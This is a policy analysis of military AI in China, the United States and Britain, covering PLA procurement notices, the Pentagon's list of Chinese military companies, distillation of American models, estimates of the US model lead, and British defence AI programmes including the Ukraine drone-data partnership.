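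In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from January 2023 to December 2024 and found 1,560 different winners. They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 (72%) were “nontraditional vendors”, meaning companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of those vendors were founded after 2010.

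| Type of supplier | Organisations with at least two contracts | Total value of their contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

*Values cover only the contracts whose notices gave one.*

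The newer companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies won far more money. Private firms make up most of the PLA's repeat AI suppliers but do not receive most of the spending. The biggest winner among the state-owned companies was China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and command systems and won 90 contracts. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state companies or research institutions with defence ties.

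The 72% figure also excludes the more than 1,000 organisations that won only one contract, and it relies on what companies report about themselves. iFlytek Digital, the most successful of the newer vendors, won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. It used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet and has been under US export restrictions since 2019. iFlytek sold its stake in 2021, but the buyers included its own executives.

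Sichuan Tengden is a success for military-civil fusion, but it also shows how blurred the line between state and private companies can be. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute started the company in 2016, and two regional governments invested in it. It then sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe the sale as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons platform.

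Universities also do military work under contract. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets to test AI on drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian tracker of defence links rated it low risk. Foreign universities that checked a Chinese partner against such a tracker could easily have missed the partner's military work.

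These purchases are a small part of China's defence spending. The 2,090 notices that gave a value total $535.5 million over two years, while total military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. But purchases are growing. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%.

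### DeepSeek, Qwen and other commercial models

The clearest recent evidence that the PLA wants China's best-known models is a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the committees found a notice of 10 July that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where soldiers practise attacking and defending computers. The model was meant to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In January 2026 the PLA had sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In October 2024 it had asked for models from another developer, Zhipu, to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them.

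These notices show that the PLA now asks for commercial models by name for jobs close to combat. The committees' Republican chairmen have an interest in showing that Chinese models are dangerous, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. From these visits they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that the unit and Zhipu have some regular line of contact, but they did not report what anyone discussed.

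DeepSeek and Qwen are available as open-weight models, so the PLA can have any contractor download and install one without the developer's help or even its knowledge. Foreign armies can do the same. A notice is therefore not proof that the model's developer works for the PLA. The developer's cooperation would matter more if the PLA wanted a special version, early access to a new model or engineers to maintain it, and the notices alone do not show whether it gets any of these.

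PLA researchers also use American models indirectly. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found that the researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Some tenders asked for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

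### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, which runs China's main search engine, to its list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list after the section of the 2021 defence act that created it. Tencent had been on it since 2025, so the list now covers three of China's most prominent AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon's deputy secretary told Congress in October 2025 that Alibaba and Baidu met the legal test, and that in February the department posted a list naming both, then withdrew it within minutes without explanation.

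A 1260H listing imposes no formal sanctions and does not stop Americans from using Qwen. But Congress has attached more and more restrictions to it, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains. The Pentagon cannot buy from listed companies or from contractors that share lobbyists with them, and from 2027 it cannot buy listed companies' products through third parties either.

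The legal test is also broader than the list's name suggests. In September 2025 a federal judge rejected some of the Pentagon's evidence against the drone maker DJI but let the Pentagon keep it on the list, because DJI could count as a "military-civil fusion contributor". It qualified partly because it had received state financial support, according to PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025). DJI complained that the same reasoning would cover many companies that are not on the list. The company is probably right, since Chinese governments at every level subsidise technology firms. A listing is therefore weak evidence that a company builds anything for the PLA.

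Alibaba and Baidu both deny that they are military companies. When news of the Pentagon's conclusion leaked in November 2025, Alibaba told a state newspaper that it was not "part of any military-civil fusion strategy" and that a listing would not affect its business because it does not sell to the US military (Global Times, *Alibaba rejects allegation as 'no basis'*, 2025). It still sued the Pentagon in June 2026, arguing in its complaint that no board member has a military affiliation and that it makes its products for retail, logistics and business computing (Daily Sabah, *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). The Chinese embassy accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to The American Bazaar.

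Alibaba's point about its products is reasonable, but under the DJI ruling a company can qualify for the list without making weapons. Its denial of any part in military-civil fusion matters more, and no court has ruled on that yet. On 26 October a judge blocked the lobbying rule as it applied to Alibaba's lobbyists. The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* notes that the company stays on the list while its main challenge continues.

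### AI and state security

The PLA has requested many surveillance tools, including some for use on its own people. One request was for a tool to scan the social media accounts of thousands of people for signs of gambling, gaming and the use of software that bypasses China's internet controls. Another was for equipment that recovers deleted data from phones and checks payment records for signs of betting. The most likely targets are soldiers whom a foreign spy could blackmail, though Probasco and colleagues could not rule out civilians.

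Other requests mostly concern security inside China. The PLA asked for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet, to work with loudspeakers that translate speech and drones that broadcast announcements. It also asked for visitor terminals at bases, which would exchange data in real time with the Ministry of Public Security's police network. The PLA's job includes both defending the country and protecting the Communist Party's rule, so the same software may well serve both purposes.

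Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In September 2026 he set out his view of AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Bloomberg, in a story republished in Business Standard as *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called the article one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about the technology. Chen worries most about the political risks. He wrote that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours, stir up social conflict and wage "cognitive warfare" against China.

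He also warned that AI makes it cheaper to find flaws in computer systems and attack the infrastructure that depends on them. He added that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather state data and trade secrets, and that Chinese users make this easier by typing sensitive information into foreign chatbots. He wrote that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate and effective military strikes are and may influence who wins a battle. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists his remedies, including a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, new laws, and more research into China's own chips and software.

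Chen called AI a new arena of rivalry among the major powers and did not argue for a slowdown. He quoted Xi's instruction to "firmly retain the initiative" in developing and governing AI, as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*. He treats AI safety largely as protecting the Party from its enemies. The dangers he described are real, but several closely match what the PLA had asked Chinese companies to build two years earlier. His article concentrates on how foreigners use these tools, so it offers little evidence of how his own ministry uses them.

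### What holds the PLA back

Chinese military experts are less confident about military AI than Chinese doctrine suggests. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published in Chinese between 2020 and 2022. The writers thought AI gave China a rare chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many worried that the PLA was still behind in developing AI and getting it to units. The articles predate ChatGPT's effect on Chinese industry and the rise of DeepSeek, so their descriptions of the technology are out of date, though their assessments of the PLA as an organisation may be less dated.

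To make up for its lack of recent combat data, the PLA has bought a lot of simulation software for war games and for training drone crews. It also asked for a quick way to translate Ukrainian documents, presumably to learn from the war in Ukraine. But a simulator reproduces its designers' assumptions about an enemy. If the designers are wrong about how American forces would fight, a model trained on the simulations will make the same mistake.

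Trust is another problem, because commanders cannot easily see why a neural network recommends one target over another and so have reason to hesitate before relying on it in battle. Some contracts address this. Beijing Jiaotong University won one for software to analyse uncertainty in a system that learns by trial and error, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University won another to study how to control a neural network that makes decisions. The Pentagon has a similar problem with Claude. PLA leaders who doubt their officers want machines to advise them, but the officers must be good enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

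Purges have made the PLA less stable. The Communist Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for bribery in 2024, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general. Both men had run the department that buys the PLA's weapons. The purges may remove officials who bought bad equipment in return for bribes, but they also give other officials a reason to avoid risky decisions, such as relying on a new and unproven system. Any estimate of how much the purges have slowed AI projects is guesswork.

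The Party's control over the armed forces adds to the difficulty. PLA commanders share authority with political officers, and important decisions go through Party committees. This process is poorly suited to using software that identifies targets that can be struck for only a few minutes. AI could strengthen central control by giving leaders in Beijing a detailed view of the battlefield and letting them direct units themselves, but only while the network is working. In its study of the 2020 contracts, CSET suggested that the PLA might protect itself against jamming by putting AI on board drones and other equipment, where it could operate with partial or full autonomy. However, the Party would no longer control a drone that kept fighting after losing contact with headquarters. Public documents do not show whether PLA leaders would rather risk losing that control or having jamming disable their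 equipment.

### What Beijing says about military AI

China's official position is more cautious than its tenders. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls on all countries, especially major powers, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude to developing and using military AI. It also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. That claim fits Beijing's objection to American technology controls, which Chen repeated in September when he condemned "hegemonism and technological barriers".

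The initiative does not define what would be imprudent or forbid any kind of weapon, so the PLA could build nearly everything on its list without breaking it. The exception is influence operations, because the initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' politics. A deepfake library in ten languages and software to influence chosen targets online would be hard to use abroad without doing these things.

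## How large is the American lead, and does it carry over to the battlefield?

In late 2026, the best public American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, probably by six to nine months. Some analysts thought in the summer that the gap had shrunk to weeks. A lead in models helps American forces only if they start using those models soon enough, and outsiders can't measure how quickly forces adopt models nearly as well as they can measure the lead itself.

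### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single score. It estimates both how hard each test is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. On this index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. These figures cover only models from December 2025 or earlier, so they leave out a busy year of later releases.

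The American lead is usually measured backwards, as the number of months since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A military planner would rather have a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model, which may be longer. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July. K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, but Chinese developers seemed likely to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its announcement in April.

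Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* compares scores instead of dates, including scores from Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) reports that in this comparison the top American model was 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one, down from 17% in 2023. The percentage is a poor measure of the lead because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the difference in points is meaningful. If the leader scores 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, enough to win some 56% of the votes. Voters therefore like the two models' answers about equally, but the models may still differ a lot at hard technical work. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure from April was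 slightly lower.

Kimi K3 made the gap look smaller for a while. In July, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a mix of tests, put it third in the world. Arena ranked it first at building web pages, according to Laurie Chen's *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China was only a few weeks behind. By mid-September, newer American models had pushed K3 down to ninth, as Chan and Castillo reported for the Associated Press. In late November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests and that Chinese models did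 slightly worse on the new ones, so part of the drop comes from the change in tests.

The estimated lead can vary by months depending on the tests used. On Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 put K3 only about one and a half months behind. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of that index, and K3 was good at programming. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below an American model that was seven months older.

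The US government's tests show a longer gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI showed a widening gap when Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. But CAISI uses some tests that developers have not seen and so cannot train for, and its results are close to Epoch AI's. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and Claude Opus 5.5.

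In their threat assessment of March 2026, the American intelligence agencies judged China to be the "most capable competitor". That judgement ranks America's rivals without estimating how far behind they are. The agencies presumably know things that Epoch AI does not, but readers of the public version cannot check them.

All the scores leave out unreleased models. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models outsiders cannot test, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it appears. American companies hold models back too. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that K3 looked so strong in July partly because American laboratories were delaying their best models.

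The newest evidence suggests that China is falling further behind. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months because Washington has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

### What distillation does

The copying method is called distillation. The term once meant only training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal those probabilities, so today's method is cruder, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions in areas where the student is weak and saves the answers. The developer also saves the teacher's reasoning,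 if it is shown, so that the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The developer then discards the poor answers and trains the student to reproduce the good ones.

A student model can improve only so much by imitating a teacher model. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the approaches that worked. The student has to make these attempts itself, so the developer still needs its own chips and well-designed problems.

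The White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April 2026 memorandum by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in an advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and concluded that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). They wrote that companies spread their requests over many accounts, resellers and cloud services to hide where they came from, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

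China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. It described distillation as "a common practice" that American companies also use, and accused Washington of double standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry is right that American companies use distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model. But Thinking Machines could do this legally because K2.5 is an open-weight model. The American complaint is mainly about fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address.

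*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) recounts how researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. These answers may be a sign of distillation, but a model could also learn them from chatbot conversations posted online, so they are weaker evidence than the account records that Anthropic has described.

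### How much of the narrowing distillation explains

It is fairly well established that Chinese companies distil American models, but not how much this helps them. Elbaum thinks it "highly likely" that distillation accounts for a significant portion of their catch-up. He argues mostly by elimination, on the grounds that Chinese laboratories lack the chips to discover frontier abilities by trial and error.

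Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates from a few patchy examples that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute. That would narrow the gap between American and Chinese developers without closing it, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as China's MiniMax and Zhipu combined. One of the essay's examples is Olmo 3, an American open model that beat its rivals after training on a sixth of the data. Its developers also used other techniques, so distillation can explain only part of that saving.

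The amount of copying also varies widely by company. Anthropic reported in February that MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek only 150,000. Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens (pieces of words), enough to improve a model noticeably, and that the effect on DeepSeek was negligible. DeepSeek may have taken more from other American companies, but Anthropic could not see that copying.

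In September the agencies added that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train K2 and K3. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 became public, so it could hardly have used Fable 5 for more than the last part of K3's training.

People who train models tend to doubt that distillation is the main cause. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a cheap start and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without such a start, though less efficiently. Beren works at Zyphra, which also distils other developers' models, so he has some interest in defending the practice, but the R1 experiment doesn't depend on his opinion. Cheung, who is much more worried about China's use of distillation, also concludes that its role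 is "not decisive".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is too confident in concluding that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, despite having learned a lot from it.

In the autumn of 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and Chinese models then fell further behind. The US government restricted rented chips at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the defences contributed.

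Distillation may matter more for a single military task than for the overall gap. Epoch AI notes that it saves much more for a developer who wants only a few narrow abilities. Cheung describes a paper in which a PLA unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, used OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 to train small models that summarise computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 does. A unit that needs one skill on modest hardware can get it this way without waiting for China to catch up overall.

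### From a model lead to a lead in the field

A new model does nothing for an army until its units can use it. The time from a model's release to its regular use in operations is the fielding delay, and it includes security checks, connection to military data, and practice. Suppose an American company releases a model and a Chinese company matches it seven months later. American units have it after the American delay. Chinese units have an equal one after seven months plus the Chinese delay. The difference between those two dates is the lead in the field:

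*lead in the field = model lead + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay*

The delays in the table are invented, since neither side publishes real ones.

| Illustration | Model lead | China's fielding delay | US fielding delay | US lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US is slower to field | 7 months | 18 months | 24 months | 7 + 18 − 24 = 1 month |
| The US is faster to field | 7 months | 24 months | 12 months | 7 + 24 − 12 = 19 months |

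In the first case, American units get the better model only a month before Chinese units get its equal. Another month of American delay would erase that lead, and with a longer delay Chinese units would get their model first, even though China built it later.

Slow military adoption cancels the American lead only if the American forces are the slower ones. If both sides take three years to absorb AI, the United States is still seven months ahead at the end. This contradicts a common argument, made by The Cipher Brief, that the lead is "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Long delays do make the outcome harder to predict, because two delays of several years can easily differ by more than seven months.

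The delay also varies within each country. Hegseth's 30-day rule might get a new chatbot to office staff within weeks, while a drone that has to work under jamming needs new hardware and a lot of testing. The US Army announced Project ARIA in March 2026 partly to develop AI for places with poor or no communications, and The Cipher Brief describes that effort as still at an early stage. In China, purges, untested officers and distrust of opaque software probably lengthen the delay by an unknown amount.

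Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon liaison officers inside AI companies and negotiating a period of exclusive access before each important release, to give American forces a head start. An existing executive order allows early federal access of up to 30 days, which shortens the American delay in the calculation by at most a month. Faster testing and integration could save much more time, though the Minab strike shows the danger of moving too quickly on bad data.

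### Whether adoption or invention decides

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses history to argue that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, gave the greatest advantage to countries that spread them widely through their economies, and that inventing them first mattered less. Spreading them took decades and required large numbers of ordinary engineers. Ding doesn't think this pattern favours China, which he has judged to be better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

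Aaron Estes, the former defence official, applies similar reasoning to war. He told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and is willing to rely on them. That would put the United States at a disadvantage if its forces adopt AI no faster than its economy, which ranks 24th for AI adoption at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore. But that figure is for civilian use, and a military can order its staff to use software.

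Cyber operations are an important exception. A small team can use a new model almost as soon as it gets one, because it has no aircraft to modify or brigades to retrain. Both fielding delays are close to zero, so nearly all of the model lead carries over. Seven months might be long enough for a country to repair its own networks, break into a rival's and leave hidden ways back in.

The largest measured gap is also in cyber. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it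 is already dangerous to a badly defended network. The simulation had no defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results are a better guide to what a government with special access could do than to what an ordinary customer could.

A cyber lead may not last, however. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best open-weight model in June was four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier ones. In August, four weeks after K3's release, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Such a warning also promotes the model, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) agreed about its ability. By November, though, Tom's Hardware described Chinese models as especially disappointing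 in cybersecurity.

AI research is the other possible exception, and it could be a much bigger one. A company with more compute can use more copies of its best model to help design the next one. Epoch AI judged in April that the gains from using AI in this way were perhaps noticeable but not "game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, the model lead will grow with each generation, and even a rival that adopts AI quickly will be using models that are further and further behind. Even without this feedback loop, a seven-month lead is a substantial advantage. By scaling01's estimate, the length of programming task that models can complete doubles about every four months, so models seven months ahead can complete tasks more than three times as long.

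Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but none had a clear answer. The question is hard partly because the two views predict different things, and few people have said in advance what would change their minds.

The best evidence for the adoption view would come from exercises or combat. Such evidence might show that well-practised units with older models regularly beat less practised units with newer ones, or that putting a better model into a system like Maven made little difference to how well its users found and checked targets. The forced replacement of Claude is close to a natural experiment, but outsiders can learn from it only if the Pentagon ever publishes the results.

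To show that a short lead can be decisive, analysts would need an example of a cyber operation that only the leading model could have carried out and whose effects lasted after the rival caught up. For research, they would need to show that the gap keeps growing while each side's share of compute stays about the same. The gap widened in late 2026, but that isn't yet enough evidence because China was also losing access to chips.

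## What can Britain do alone, and where does it depend on others?

Britain has no lead in AI models, so its military plans depend on adopting other countries' technology quickly and keeping enough control to go on using it. It can afford drones, a targeting network and some specialised British models, but not a rival to the strongest American models. American companies also supply much of the software that its forces already use.

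### Britain's scale

The government's Defence Investment Plan, published on 30 June 2026, provides £298 billion for the armed forces over four years. *Fresh funding aimed at UK Armed Forces' transformation* (2026), from the defence industry trade body ADS, reports that annual funding will rise from £54 billion under the previous government to almost £80 billion by 2029. The plan averages about $98 billion a year. The United States spends roughly ten times as much, and China spends several hundred billion dollars.

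The gap in AI is wider. Private investment in American AI in 2025 was nearly three times Britain's annual defence budget. By Epoch AI's count, the United States and China had about nine-tenths of the world's AI cluster performance, and Britain and every other country combined had the rest.

Some of the British money also depends on savings that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has yet to make. The plan requires over £10 billion in savings, according to *DefTech and the DIP* by techUK, the technology industry's trade body.

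### What the money buys

Schwarz, in *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, quotes the 2025 Strategic Defence Review's aim of making the armed forces "ten times more lethal", partly through AI and autonomy. Lethality has no agreed unit, so it will be hard to tell whether the forces meet this aim. In *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*, the UK government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems and nearly £1 billion for lasers and other directed-energy weapons.

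A year later, the government promised more than £5 billion for drones and autonomous systems in its investment plan. War on the Rocks reports the same money as $6.6 billion. In its *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, the government called it the country's largest ever investment in drone warfare. The new promise probably overlaps with the earlier £4 billion, so adding the two would exaggerate the total.

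The other large item is the digital targeting web, a network meant to connect anything that can find a target with anything that can hit it. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the review, told MPs that he regretted the word "targeting" and prefers "digital kill web", according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against such weapons. He also told them that the web is "the architecture of command and control now". *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the investment plan gives the web an additional £1.8 billion. Of the funding up to 2030, £740 million will go on connecting sensors, commanders and weapons. The government intends to spend at least £17 billion more on the web and its underlying networks between 2030 and 2035, though a later government could easily change that.

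The Army's version is called Project Asgard. In an exercise in Estonia, it combined a data system that small infantry units can carry, a network that speeds up the choice of targets, and the DART 250, a drone that destroys itself on impact and flies three times as far as the Army's current long-range rockets. Drone Wars' *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* identifies the software as Lattice, from the American company Anduril, which links the units, and Altra, from the German company Helsing, which recognises targets. Britain's most advanced targeting network therefore depends on two foreign suppliers.

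Hundreds of soldiers used the targeting web in another Asgard exercise in May 2026, and the UK Commando Force has tested an early version in Norway. The officer in charge told the defence publisher Janes in March that an "incremental uplift" would arrive by the end of the year. The public evidence comes from exercises, so it doesn't show how the targeting web would cope if a capable enemy tried to jam it.

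### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or RAID, to get AI to units faster. It works on intelligence analysis, understanding radio signals and jamming, planning, and drone swarms. According to the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*, it reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff and has £100 million in funding. That is about 0.03% of the investment plan and less than half the value of the MOD's latest agreement with Palantir.

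RAID is exempt from the standard financial and procedural controls, according to GovConExec's *UK Launches Taskforce RAID to Speed Military AI Deployment*. This may not be enough. Coulter, writing for the start-up publication Sifted, reports that some founders and investors expected the MOD's slow purchasing to hold RAID back. They have an interest in complaining because they want contracts, but they also know the process better than most outsiders. RAID can try out a product quickly but may still have to hand it to the ordinary purchasing system when a whole brigade needs it.

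Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said at London Tech Week that Britain will have a clear advantage if it can "keep pace with the frontier" and take up new models every six months or sooner, and that "if we don't, we'll lose" (City AM's *UK defence chief*). Because Britain doesn't make the models, the adoption argument works for it only as long as somebody else keeps supplying them.

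The MOD's leaders acknowledge this in their letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), which lists working with the US government to get access to frontier American models among its actions. The letter also promises purchasing rules that avoid dependence on one supplier, AI-enabled elements in every major exercise, and frontier models on networks of every classification "as soon as possible". Hegseth gave his department 30 days for the equivalent task. The British letter sets no deadline, which is more cautious but makes failure harder to spot.

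Other projects are smaller. The Royal Air Force's Project BOYD, which uses AI to plan operations faster, has so far consisted of a series of demonstrations, according to the UK Defence Journal.

The intelligence agencies disclose much less. GCHQ, which intercepts communications, said in 2021 that it wanted AI to help trace trafficking networks and detect fake media, but has published little about what it now uses. The government has disclosed slightly more about defence intelligence, announcing that defence intelligence staff will use Google's AI and data tools to share classified information with American colleagues.

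### What Ukraine offers

Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. It gives Britain access to the database of Avengers AI Labs, which holds pictures and video that Ukrainian drones recorded with daylight and thermal cameras. The database contains over six million detections of objects such as tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and Shahed attack drones, according to the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*. Each detection is presumably one sighting, so a single tank filmed for a minute could account for many.

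A target-recognition model learns from sightings like these. Its developer gives it images in which someone has labelled the objects, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts it after each mistake. The model works best on scenes that resemble its training images. A tank under netting, filmed by a thermal camera on a shaking drone, looks very little like the photographs of tanks on the internet.

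An American company can buy more computing power and hire more engineers than any British one, but it can't produce wartime drone images like those Ukraine's forces have recorded. Ukraine decides who gets those images. American firms have some experience in Ukraine, and the British government has promoted Palantir's software as tested there. But a company whose software helps an army plan strikes doesn't automatically own the army's drone footage. Britain may not remain the only foreign partner with access to it, though.

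The database is also limited because it mostly shows Russian equipment in Ukrainian fields and towns, and it will become outdated as both armies change their vehicles and camouflage. The MOD's announcement mentions swarms that could hunt submarines in the North Atlantic, but aerial pictures are almost useless for training a model to find submarines by sound.

Up to 12 British companies will get access at first, through a competition that RAID runs. Their proposals must be useful to both countries and may cover recognising and tracking targets, combining information from many sensors, or keeping a swarm together when jamming has cut its communications. The MOD promises "appropriate human involvement" in any decisions but doesn't define the phrase in the announcement.

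Britain's contribution is less clearly defined. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* offers Ukraine the help of British universities, researchers and technology companies. Three start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, have joined pilot projects. The first project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders, including protesters, at military bases. Another concerns low-power AI chips for drones and robots. Ukraine would benefit a good deal from such chips, but the two countries are only exploring the idea so far.

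Under the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* with Ukraine, each country keeps control of its own data, national export controls still apply, and both must agree before anything they develop goes to other allies. The declaration creates no legal obligations. If Ukraine ended the arrangement, British companies would lose access to new data but would presumably keep the models they had already trained, unless the terms of access require them to delete those. Britain therefore depends on Ukraine for new data, but the harm from losing it would be gradual.

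### Building at home

The £500 million Sovereign AI programme is the main attempt to build British alternatives. American AI companies raised more than that from private investors on an average day in 2025, so the programme can't finance a competitor to OpenAI or Anthropic and backs narrower projects instead.

One branch is a £180 million scheme that makes the government an early customer for British start-ups. The government announced the scheme's first two contracts on 2 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* values them at £5.1 million together, under 3% of the scheme's total. A second round opens on 7 December.

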